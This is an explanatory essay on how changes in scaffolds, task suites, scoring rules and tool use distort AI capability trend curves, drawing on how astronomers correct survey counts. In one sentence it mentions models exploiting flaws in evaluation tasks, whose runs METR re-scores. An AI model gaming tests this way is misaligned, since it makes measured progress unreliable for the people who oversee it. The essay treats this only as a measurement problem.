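# How changes in measurement instruments distort the trend curves used to forecast AI capabilities

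## What a capability trend curve shows, and how the measuring instrument enters it

A capability trend curve plots the performance of AI models, or the resources used to make them, over time. Forecasters fit a line through the points and extend it past the last one. They usually use a logarithmic vertical axis, so that exponential growth appears as a straight line, and they express the slope as the plotted quantity's doubling time.

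Forecasts use three kinds of curve. The oldest kind for capabilities plots scores on a benchmark, a standard test with a fixed set of tasks (the task suite) and a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark gives only a short curve because it saturates, meaning that the best models fail too few of its tasks for it to tell them apart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) observes that benchmarks are saturating faster and faster. Forecasters therefore also combine many benchmarks into one index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which draws on roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026).

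Another kind of curve plots time horizons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced this measure in 2025. It expresses a model's ability as the time a skilled human needs to do the tasks the model can do.

Finally, compute curves plot the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Compute is an input, not a capability, but some forecasters use it to predict benchmark scores. An early estimate by Amodei and Hernandez, cited by Kwa and colleagues, was that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

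These slopes influence both forecasts and policy advocacy. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regards METR's graph as the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the same graph with helping to set off advocacy for slowing AI development. In *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster puts growth at about tenfold a year (doubling about every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (about every 7.6 months), and says the current rate suggests a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. The faster figure came from an update in which METR also changed its tasks.

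Companies have also tied rules to capability measurements, and at least one of these rules refers directly to a rate. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for capabilities progressing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's estimate for Anthropic is a rate about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If that period is the right baseline, a moderate error in the slope could put Anthropic on either side of the threshold.

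### How to read a time horizon

To measure a horizon, Kwa and colleagues first paid professionals to attempt software tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For tasks without a successful timed attempt they used an estimate. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve for each model:

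p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability of success, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the human completion time for tasks on which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. The slope β sets how steeply predicted success falls as tasks get longer.

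The formula is easier to read as odds, p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes, so it had an even chance on tasks that take a person about an hour and succeeded four times in five on quarter-hour tasks. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (59/15)^β must equal 4, which puts β very close to 1. With β at 1, the odds are h divided by t. On a four-hour task, the model therefore had odds of 59 to 240, or about one chance in five.

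A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour job. METR's suites consist mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and even within them, 50% is an average over uneven results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

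In a separate step, Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of h on the models' release dates to estimate the trend, and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding and not built into the fit.

In January 2026, Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a forecast from the trend in the usual way. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By March, she already considered this much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because a new model had an estimated horizon of about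 12 hours and had been released only two and a half months after the previous leader.

### How the instrument gets into the slope

Nguyen and Fithian stress that a time horizon, unlike the quantity behind Moore's law, is a statistical estimate and not a direct reading of something physical. The measuring instrument is everything that turns a model's performance into a point on the curve: the tasks, the scoring, the software around the model, the statistical fit and the counting rules. The software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step is called a scaffold. Choosing a scaffold is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, which also includes choosing the prompts, the number of attempts and the computing budget. All of these can change while new points are being added to the curve.

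Astronomers have a simple way to write down what such changes do to a count. Suppose that N(t) objects of some kind really exist at time t, and that a survey detects only a share C(t) of them, its completeness. Then

observed N(t) = C(t) × true N(t)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to time gives

observed growth rate = true growth rate + growth rate of C

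A growth rate is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, so the same relation in terms of doubling times is 1/T_observed = 1/T_true + 1/T_C, where T_C is the doubling time of completeness (negative if completeness is falling).

Consider a toy case. The true number doubles every 12 months, so it grows fourfold in 24 months. Over the same 24 months completeness triples. The observed count then grows by 4 × 3 = 12 times, which is 3.58 doublings, and 24 months divided by 3.58 gives an apparent doubling time of about 6.7 months. With 100 real objects at the start, the possibilities look like this:

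| Completeness over 24 months | Real objects | Observed objects | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 30% | 100 → 400 | 30 → 120 | 12 months |
| Rises from 30% to 90% | 100 → 400 | 30 → 360 | 6.7 months |
| Falls from 90% to 30% | 100 → 400 | 90 → 120 | 58 months |

The real growth is the same in every row. Someone who extended the middle row for another 24 months would predict 360 × 12 = 4,320 observed objects, although only 1,600 would exist. Completeness cannot exceed 100%, so survey improvements must eventually stop adding to the observed growth, which would then slow even if the real growth stayed the same.

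As the top row shows, an instrument that always misses 70% of everything still gives the right doubling time, because a constant error moves the curve up or down without changing its slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues could argue that their trend would remain informative even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten. At 212 days per doubling, an error of that size shifts a predicted date by about 23 months. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this for one part of the instrument, the human task times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The exception, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is a bias that grows along the scale, which would arise if the harder tasks had stronger human testers.

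Applying the identity for counts to AI curves is a proposal, not an established method, and the fit is looser. For a time horizon, a factor k(t) replaces completeness. It is the horizon a model gets from the instrument in use at time t, divided by the horizon the same model would get from a fixed reference instrument. Growth in k adds to the slope just as growth in C does. But k can exceed 1 and has no natural ceiling, and the reference instrument is a choice. Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks, so there is no true horizon independent of such a choice. For an index like Epoch's, whose points already sit on a roughly linear scale, the error must be subtracted rather than divided out.

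The arithmetic is still useful despite these limits. Suppose a company measured its progress by time horizon, which had been doubling every 7 months, and had a rule that took effect when progress reached twice that rate. If k doubled every 14 months, real progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate would appear to reach the threshold.

### Three ways the instrument can bend a curve

**A better detector.** Later models may get better tools, longer runs or a suite that contains harder tasks. The instrument then registers ability that an earlier version would have missed, k rises, and the curve is too steep. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model on a small development set of tasks, from a range that includes coding tools built by the model developers. This is sensible for finding out what each model can do, but it means the instrument differs slightly from point to point. A new model tested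 in a scaffold that suits its predecessors will instead score below its ability and flatten the curve. A replacement suite can also move old and new points together. When METR moved from its first suite (TH1) to TH1.1 in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models and found that their horizons had changed somewhat (METR, 2026).

Scores on a plain benchmark cannot pass 100%, so they level off and the trend curve understates further progress. Lewis rightly warns that this levelling off does not prove that AI progress has slowed.

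Time horizons behave less predictably, because the fitted curve can place h at lengths where there are few tasks to constrain it. The 12-hour estimate that upset Cotra's forecast had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 25 months of the long-run trend. METR (2026) described TH1.1 as nearly saturated in a February progress report, and from May its page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

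Near saturation, small choices in the analysis also begin to matter. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the statistical fit had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If the last point on a two-year curve with a 7-month doubling time dropped by 20% and the first point stayed the same, the doubling time would become 7.7 months. The mistake had made progress look faster than it was, whereas saturation makes progress on a plain score look slower. In November 2026, METR published results from a further suite, TH2. The full title of the post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

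**The counting rule** determines what qualifies as a success, which operations belong to training, and which models go on the graph. A more generous rule for later entries makes the curve steeper, and a stricter one makes it flatter. For example, METR re-scores runs in which a model exploited a flaw in the task. If it had begun to do so only for recent models, their time horizons would fall relative to those of older models. Applying the new rule to every point avoids most of this distortion.

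The choice of models affects the curve more subtly. Trend curves often include only models that beat all earlier ones, so more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed this by preparing the data in four ways, including daily interpolation between record-setting models. Three of its four measures showed acceleration, and the main conclusions held under all four preparations. Release frequency is therefore unlikely to explain the acceleration, but the tests themselves still might. Lewis suspects that the time-horizon suite and the Epoch index share an artefact from newer tests that separate models more sharply. Omitting a leading model also distorts the curve, leaving a flat stretch followed by a jump, and METR cautions that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

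Several distortions can act on one curve at once, and they can cancel. Better scaffolds might add to the slope just as saturation takes away from it, leaving a straight line that looks trustworthy. Lewis gives a version of this for benchmark indices: real progress could slow while new benchmarks spread the models further apart, and the index would go on rising steadily. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence of a stable instrument. The instrument needs checks of its own, for which the corrections that astronomers make to exoplanet counts supply the pattern. They come in this order:

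1. Separate better models from better test set-ups.
2. Re-measure old models when the test changes.
3. Find the range in which the test still measures.
4. Look for errors in the difficulty scale.
5. Test the joins where several benchmarks form one scale.
6. Audit what compute figures include.
7. Compare the curve with an independent measure.
8. Fit and extrapolate with the instrument's history included.

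## How astronomers correct a count for what the survey missed

Exoplanets are planets that orbit stars other than the Sun. For decades the number of known exoplanets followed an almost straight line on a logarithmic axis, and the astronomer Eric Mamajek (2016), in *Cumulative Number of Exoplanets Discoveries Versus Time*, fitted an equation to it:

log₁₀ N = −262.7112 + 0.13209 × year

N is the number of confirmed planets in NASA's archive discovered by a given year. The doubling time is log₁₀ 2 divided by the slope, 0.30103/0.13209, which is 2.28 years or about 27 months. (Mamajek's page has ln where it should have log₁₀, but the result is right.) A similar plot he made in 2008, before the Kepler space telescope launched, gave a doubling time of 29 months. The rate had therefore barely changed since 1989, and few AI trend curves have as long a record.

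Mamajek called any extrapolation of the line wild, and it soon overshot the actual count. The line projected about 12,600 planets for November 2019, but *Exoplanet Vision 2050* (Heller and Kiss, 2019) reports that the archive listed 4,099. For September 2025 it projected about 73,000 (59,000 if the equation's years mean whole calendar years). Scientific American's *Astronomers' Exoplanet Haul Tops 6,000 Alien Worlds* reports that the archive then held 6,007, so the line was too high by a factor of 12. IPAC's *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!* gives 6,445 for October 2026, when the line passed 100,000. Between the 2019 and 2025 counts, the doubling time was about ten and a half years.

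### What drove the curve, and why it bent

The number of planets in the Galaxy hardly changed during these decades, so in the identity from the previous section, the true growth rate was practically zero and the whole slope came from growth in completeness. AI models really do improve, so their curves are a less extreme case. But the count of known planets shows that a trend can stay straight for 27 years, even through a change in the main detection method, without any real growth in the thing being counted.

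Astronomers found the first hundred or so exoplanets almost entirely by radial velocity. A planet's gravity makes its star wobble, and the wobble shifts the wavelength of the starlight. Kepler, launched in 2009, used transits instead, measuring the small, regular dip in a star's brightness when a planet passes in front of it. In 2012 transits overtook radial velocity in yearly discoveries for the first time, according to *The NASA Exoplanet Archive* (2013). Of the 6,366 planets that the archive listed in September 2026, 4,708 came from transits and 1,200 from radial velocity. Kepler's original mission supplied 2,787. Scientific American's *A Plethora of Planets* (2011) gave three reasons for the take-off, all concerning the observers: better instruments, more researchers and a snowball effect from early successes.

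The counting rule also contributed. In May 2016, five months before Mamajek posted his fit, the Kepler team added 1,284 planets in a single announcement. Until then, astronomers had mostly verified candidates one at a time, but a new statistical method let the team accept every candidate with a probability above 99% of being a planet. JPL's *NASA's Kepler Mission Announces Largest Collection of Planets Ever Discovered* (2016) puts the new total at just over 3,200, so the count rose by about two thirds in a day, as much as the trend would have added in 20 months. Catalogues also disagreed about what to include. Scientific American's *Why It Is Impossible to Pinpoint the 1,000th Exoplanet* reports that three of them at one point held 992, 909 and 732 planets, and the gap between the largest and the smallest was equal to a year of growth.

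To stay on the trend line, astronomers would have had to double the total number of known planets every 27 months. Kepler made that possible for a while, but it watched its original star field for only four years. By September 2026, its second mission, K2, had added 549 confirmed planets, and its successor, TESS, had added 936. Delays in confirming planets explain only a little of the shortfall. Even if all of the roughly 7,800 unconfirmed candidates that the archive listed from the three missions were planets, the total would still be about a seventh of the trend line's value.

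The curve may steepen again. Heller and Kiss noted that the trend would lead to almost 100 million planets by 2050, which they called ridiculously large. They also added up the expected yields of planned missions and got 105,000 to 260,000 planets by 2030. Much of that total depended on the Roman Space Telescope, which they expected to launch in 2025 and which launched in August 2026, as Astronomy Now reported. Jessie Christiansen, chief scientist of NASA's exoplanet institute at Caltech, told Scientific American that Roman could bring the total to 100,000 within six or seven years. Christiansen, McElroy and colleagues (2025), in *The NASA Exoplanet Archive and Exoplanet Follow-up Observing Program*, still describe the growth as exponential. Whether it stays exponential depends on the telescopes, so a forecaster would do better to study launch schedules and expected yields than to extend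 the old trend.

### Defining the population and measuring what a search misses

To estimate how common planets are, astronomers correct the number they detect instead of extrapolating from it. They define a population of planets, measure what share of it their search would detect, weight the detections to account for the planets it would miss, and carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate.

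Petigura, Howard and Marcy (2013), in *Prevalence of Earth-size planets orbiting Sun-like stars*, began with the 188,329 stars that Kepler had observed, kept the 42,557 that were Sun-like, bright and well characterised, and estimated what fraction of these have a planet of a given size and orbital period. The result depends strongly on the definition of the habitable zone, the range of orbits on which a planet could have liquid water on its surface. With a broad definition, they estimated that 22% of the stars have an Earth-size planet there. With two narrower published definitions, the figure was 5.8% or 8.6%. The estimate also depends on the definition of "Earth-size". *Are We There Yet?* (2025) notes that lowering the minimum radius from 0.75 to 0.5 Earth radii can more than double the estimate, because the added planets are hard to detect and each detection therefore represents many that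 the survey missed.

A correction also needs a catalogue made with a single, uniform procedure. NASA's table of confirmed planets is unsuitable because different teams confirmed its entries in different ways. Its completeness is therefore nearly impossible to measure, according to Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025) in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (η⊕ is the number of rocky planets in the habitable zone per Sun-like star). So astronomers can't simply correct the count that Mamajek fitted. They instead use Kepler's final catalogue, DR25, which the Kepler team produced by running one automated procedure on all the data.

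Astronomers next need to find the selection function, the probability that the search detects a planet with given properties. Some researchers have assumed a formula for it, or kept only signals so strong that the search presumably catches them all. Petigura and colleagues measured it using a method called injection and recovery. They inserted 40,000 artificial dips into Kepler's real brightness data, ran their search software as usual and recorded what fraction it recovered at each combination of size and period. Real data include the flickering of stars and the faults of the camera, which a noise model may leave out. Petigura and colleagues think such a model gives only relative completeness.

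The Kepler team did the same on a larger scale. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team added one planet-like signal to each of 146,295 targets, and the software recovered 45,281 of them, or 31%. The team had deliberately made many signals too weak to detect, in order to trace how detection fades, so this share is not Kepler's completeness. For strong signals, recovery averaged 90–95%. It was 95–96% for most orbital periods up to 300 days and 87–91% for the longest. A recovery rate therefore means little without a description of the injected signals, just as a benchmark score means little without a description of the tasks.

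Injecting one signal per star measures only the average completeness across stars. In further experiments, the team injected about 600,000 signals into each of roughly 100 stars and about 2,000 into each of some 30,000 others. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017) reports that completeness differed significantly from star to star in these tests. It also varied significantly between versions of the software. Christiansen and colleagues therefore insist that anyone correcting a catalogue use the completeness of the software version that produced it.

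*Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) calculates the chance that a planet enters the catalogue by multiplying three probabilities: that the planet's orbit is tilted so that it crosses the star as seen from Earth, that the software detects the dip in starlight, and that the detection survives the automated checks for false signals. With made-up values of 0.5%, 80% and 90%, the product is 0.36%, so each catalogued planet would stand for about 278 real ones.

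### Weighting the detections and carrying the uncertainty through

Suppose a survey finds 12 small planets, for which its completeness is 4%, and 90 large planets, for which its completeness is 30%. Dividing each count by its completeness gives 12/0.04 = 300 and 90/0.30 = 300. The two kinds are equally common, although the catalogue contains 7.5 large planets for every small one.

Petigura and colleagues applied this weighting to each planet separately:

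f = (1/n) × Σ 1/(pᵢ Cᵢ)

Here f is the number of planets per star in a chosen range of size and period, n is the number of stars (42,557), pᵢ is the probability that planet i's orbit produces transits, and Cᵢ is the completeness for a planet of its size and period. The sum runs over the detected planets in that range. From 603 detections in all, they estimated that 26 ± 3% of Sun-like stars have a planet of one to two Earth radii with a period of 5 to 100 days.

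The search had no detections to scale up for periods of 200 to 400 days, close to Earth's own. Transit probability in that range was about 0.5% and completeness about 10%, so one detection would have represented some 2,000 planets, or nearly 5% of the stars. Petigura and colleagues could set only an upper limit of 12% from the data, so they extrapolated to get an estimate. They assumed that planets are equally common in equal intervals of log period, and arrived at 5.7%.

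They tested the assumption on periods for which they had measured the rate. Extrapolating from periods of 12.5–50 days to 50–100 days gave 6.5%, and the measured value was 5.8 ± 1.6%. This is a good test, and AI forecasters can copy it. But it did not show that the assumption holds at longer periods, because the measured rate for 100–200 days was only 3.2 ± 1.6%, which is compatible with either a constant rate or one that was already falling.

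Foreman-Mackey, Hogg and Morton (2014), in *Exoplanet population inference and the abundance of Earth analogs*, then reanalysed the same catalogue with the same measured completeness. They dropped the constant rate, assumed only that the rate changes smoothly with size and period, and allowed for errors in the planets' measured sizes. Their rate for Earth analogs was about 0.02 per star per natural logarithmic unit of period and radius, about a sixth of the earlier analysis's 0.12, mainly because the two teams extrapolated differently. Spread evenly over the 200–400 day range, 0.02 corresponds to about 1% of stars, compared with 5.7% in the earlier analysis.

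Foreman-Mackey and colleagues also argue against dividing by completeness as a general method. It is simple, but probability theory justifies it only as a special case, when completeness varies smoothly. They instead propose a true rate, multiply it by completeness to predict the catalogue, and calculate how probable the real catalogue is under that prediction. Unlike a sum over detections, this method uses empty regions as evidence, and it can also account for measurement errors.

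The toy survey shows why uncertainty grows where completeness is low. Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so 12 ± 3.5 detections at 4% completeness imply 300 ± 87 planets, while 90 ± 9.5 detections at 30% completeness imply 300 ± 32. An error in the completeness value can change the estimate even more. If the true completeness is 3% or 5% instead of 4%, the 12 detections imply 400 or 240 planets. At 30% completeness, an error of one percentage point changes the estimate by only about 10 planets.

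Later revisions to the real estimates were often larger than the error bars. Bryson and colleagues describe two revisions that each halved the estimated rate of small planets on long orbits or of planets similar to Earth. One came from better measurements of the stars' sizes, and the other from correcting for false alarms, which were numerous because a fault in Kepler's electronics produced dips that recurred about once a year. To estimate how many false alarms the catalogue contained, the Kepler team inverted the brightness data. This turned real transits into brightenings, which the software could not detect as planets, but left much of the instrumental noise looking the same, so any planet the software still found had to be false. More recently, *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026) examined stars with an unseen companion star, whose light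 makes a planet's dip shallower. If the planets orbit the fainter star, the estimated rate is nearly 50% higher when 45% of stars have companions than when 20% do.

Weighting cannot correct a count where completeness is zero. The Kepler team required three transits, and its data span 1,420 days, so it could not detect any planet with a period above 710 days. Injection tests covered periods only up to 500 days. The habitable zones of many Sun-like stars extend beyond these limits, and published values of η⊕ still differ more than tenfold. Bryson and colleagues note that the disagreement persisted after 2019, when the catalogue and the stellar data had stabilised. Corrections are dependable where a survey detects a fair share of what exists, but they become extrapolation near the survey's detection limit.

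### Limits on brightness, and objects found twice

Surveys of stars and galaxies have a related problem called Malmquist bias. A survey that can detect only objects above a certain apparent brightness finds luminous objects out to much greater distances than faint ones, so its catalogue makes the population look more luminous than it is. An object with 100 times the luminosity remains visible at 10 times the distance, and therefore within 1,000 times the volume. If both kinds are equally common, the catalogue contains 1,000 luminous objects for each faint one. The standard remedy, as *New Statistical Methods for Analysis of Large Surveys* explains, is to weight each object by 1/Vmax, where Vmax is the volume within which the survey could have detected it. (Eddington bias, which arises when random measurement errors push objects across a limit, is a separate problem.)

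Astronomers also use Vmax to test whether a survey is complete. They divide V, the volume out to an object's actual distance, by Vmax. An object four times as bright as the survey's limit could be twice as far away and still appear in the catalogue, so its V/Vmax is (1/2)³, or 1/8. If objects are evenly distributed in space and the survey misses none brighter than its limit, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 1/2. For 100 objects, the average should fall within about 0.03 of 1/2 in two cases out of three.

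Maarten Schmidt made the test famous in 1968 by applying it to quasars, the extremely luminous centres of distant galaxies. *V/Vmax statistic and Neo-Classic Cosmological Tests* recounts that their average was significantly above 1/2 whatever cosmological model he assumed. Light from distant objects left them long ago, so this meant that quasars had been more numerous or more luminous in the past. An average below 1/2 is harder to interpret, because the population may have been sparser in the past or the survey may be missing objects close to its limit. *Shedding Light on the Galaxy Luminosity Function* (2011) treats a departure from 1/2 as a possible sign of either selection bias or evolution. For a real survey, *The Star Formation Reference Survey. IV* (2021) found a deviation of only about 3% and attributed it mainly to an assumption about how redshift changes the measured brightness of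 distant galaxies.

Astronomers can estimate how complete an asteroid catalogue is from repeat detections, without using artificial signals. If a survey detects 500 asteroids of a certain size in a year and 190 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue contains roughly 190/500, or 38%, of all asteroids that size. If it lists 3,800, the population is about 10,000. Harris and D'Abramo used this method for near-Earth asteroids in 2015, according to *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016).

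The calculation assumes that known and unknown asteroids are equally easy to detect, which is usually false. Asteroids that one survey finds easily tend to be easy for the next one too, so the calculation overestimates the share already known and underestimates the population. For example, an asteroid whose orbital period is close to a simple multiple of a year can stay badly placed for observers on Earth for many years. A second estimate based on different assumptions helps check the result. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) simulated what past surveys would have found in a model population and put completeness at about 38% for near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres. Harris and Chodas published a consistent estimate in 2021.

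### What carries over to AI curves

Each of these methods suggests a check on an AI trend curve. The pairings are proposals, and some are closer than others.

| What astronomers do | Counterpart for an AI curve | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Measure completeness anew for each version of the search software | Run the same model in the old and the new scaffold | Separate better models from better test set-ups |
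| Look for known objects in a new survey | Run an overlap set, models measured with both the old and the new instrument | Re-measure old models when the test changes |
| Inject artificial signals and find where recovery fades; use V/Vmax to look for losses near the limit | Run simulated models through the test, and see whether real models crowd against its upper end | Find the range in which the test still measures |
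| Correct for Malmquist bias | Ask whether only the strongest human testers finished the longest tasks | Look for errors in the difficulty scale |
| Use one uniform catalogue instead of a table of mixed origin | See whether the slope changes when one benchmark is left out | Test the joins where several benchmarks form one scale |
| Fix the rule for what counts as a planet | Apply one definition of training compute to all models | Audit what compute figures include |
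| Compare estimates of completeness from different methods | Compare the slope with that of a measure that uses different tasks | Compare the curve with an independent measure |
| Model completeness and the true rate together, and test extrapolations on known ranges | Include changes of instrument in the fit, and predict past points from earlier ones | Fit and extrapolate with the instrument's history included |

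The largest difference between the planet survey and AI evaluations is the population being sampled. Petigura and colleagues could list their 42,557 stars, and each star has a definite number of planets whether or not anyone finds them. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that AI might do, or an agreed way to sample from it. The share of tasks that a suite covers is therefore undefined, and a forecaster can only compare suites with one another. If a new suite gives the same models horizons 30% longer than the old one did, the forecaster can remove that step from the curve without knowing which suite is closer to the truth.

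The difficulty of an AI task is also harder to describe than the difficulty of detecting a planet. In a transit search, a single measure of signal strength predicts detection fairly well, and physics relates that measure to the sizes of the planet and its star, although the Kepler team found that noise and stellar temperature also affected detection. Task length predicts an AI model's success much less reliably, as GPT-5's uneven results on METR tasks of similar length showed. Two suites with the same mix of task lengths can therefore give the same model different horizons, and the difference can vary between models.

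Planets do not change in response to a survey, but AI developers know which tests people watch and can train their models on similar tasks. Scores on a well-known suite may then rise faster than ability on other work. Re-measuring old models on a new suite does not fully solve this. If developers trained those models towards the old suite, the models will do worse on the new one, which will make it look harder than it is. A correction based on that comparison would raise the scores of later models too much and make the curve too steep. Models finished before either suite became known are safer for the comparison, although they may be too weak to provide much information about the hardest tasks.

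## Separate better models from better test set-ups

Kepler's completeness differed between versions of its search software, although the stars were the same. The equivalent check for an AI test is to keep the model the same, change the set-up and record how much the score changes. The set-up includes the scaffold, the tools, the prompt, the number of attempts and the token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write (a token is a word or part of one).

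A different scaffold alone can change a score a great deal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that call for web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold (ReAct) was a simple loop of thinking and acting, another made the model write a plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

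Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the distortion from scaffolds will fade as models improve.

Token budgets matter because some scaffolds use far more tokens than others. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A tight token limit would lower the scores of the scaffolds that use the most tokens.

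Extra attempts can lengthen a model's measured time horizon without any change in the model. Suppose a model gets four independent attempts at each task and needs only one success. It then has a 50% chance on tasks where a single attempt succeeds 16% of the time, because 1 − 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. With β = 1 in the time-horizon formula, those tasks are 5.3 times as long as the model's single-attempt 50% horizon, a gain of 2.4 doublings. Real gains are smaller because attempts are not independent. GPT-5, for example, failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

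### How METR runs an evaluation

METR's staff first set up access to a model and learn how it behaves. They use the small development set to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all, with limits on tokens and time. Afterwards they check whether the token budget was large enough and look for cheating. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Starace notes that METR did not put equal effort into every model for the original time-horizon paper, spending two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others.

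In February, METR (2026) tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds disadvantaged models. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples and Codex did so in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 to 32 million, barely changed its horizon. These results are compatible with Starace's larger gaps because METR compared two well-developed scaffolds for each model. Choosing between two good scaffolds may matter little even if a poor one would substantially lower a model's measured performance.

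METR also changed the system that runs its tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect, METR compared five models on the same TH1 tasks in both systems:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) | Change | Significant difference in task scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% | Yes |
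| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% | No |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% | No |

The significance test compared each model's scores task by task, and only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, but its 95% interval in Inspect ran from 71 to 437 minutes, so the rise may be due to chance.

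Even so, changing the system affects the slope. A line fitted through the five horizons by release date gives a doubling time of about 122 days in Vivaria and 105 days in Inspect. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models. If its horizon had stayed at 9.2 minutes, the Inspect doubling time would be 118 days. A new set-up that suits an old model less well can therefore make progress look faster.

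METR repeated the comparison for three models on its newer tasks and found much smaller differences: 6 versus 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 versus 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 versus 119 for o3. It concluded that the revision from TH1 to TH1.1 came mostly from the new tasks and random variation, and relatively little from the change of system.

### Tools and the rise on Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. In early 2025 the best model scored 8% without tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The 66-point rise therefore reflects both better models and the use of tools.

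Several slightly older models have scores in both conditions. The scores for three Claude models come from the software company Vellum, those for Mythos Preview from the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, and those for DeepSeek's model from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 points |
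| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 points |

Without tools, the rise in scores from early 2025 to Fable 5.1 is 52.9 points instead of 57, so tools account for only 7% of it. If tools added 4 to 8 points to Fable 5.2, as they did to the other Claude models, it would score about 66–70% without them. Tools would then explain roughly 6–12% of the 66-point rise to Fable 5.2, so most of it would remain without them.

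The same mistake distorts the trend more over a short period. Between June and November 2026, the score with tools rose from 63.8% for Fable 5 to 74.2% for Fable 5.2, a gain of 10.4 points. Someone who compared Fable 5's score without tools to Fable 5.2's score with tools would find a gain of 16.4 points and overstate five months of progress by more than half.

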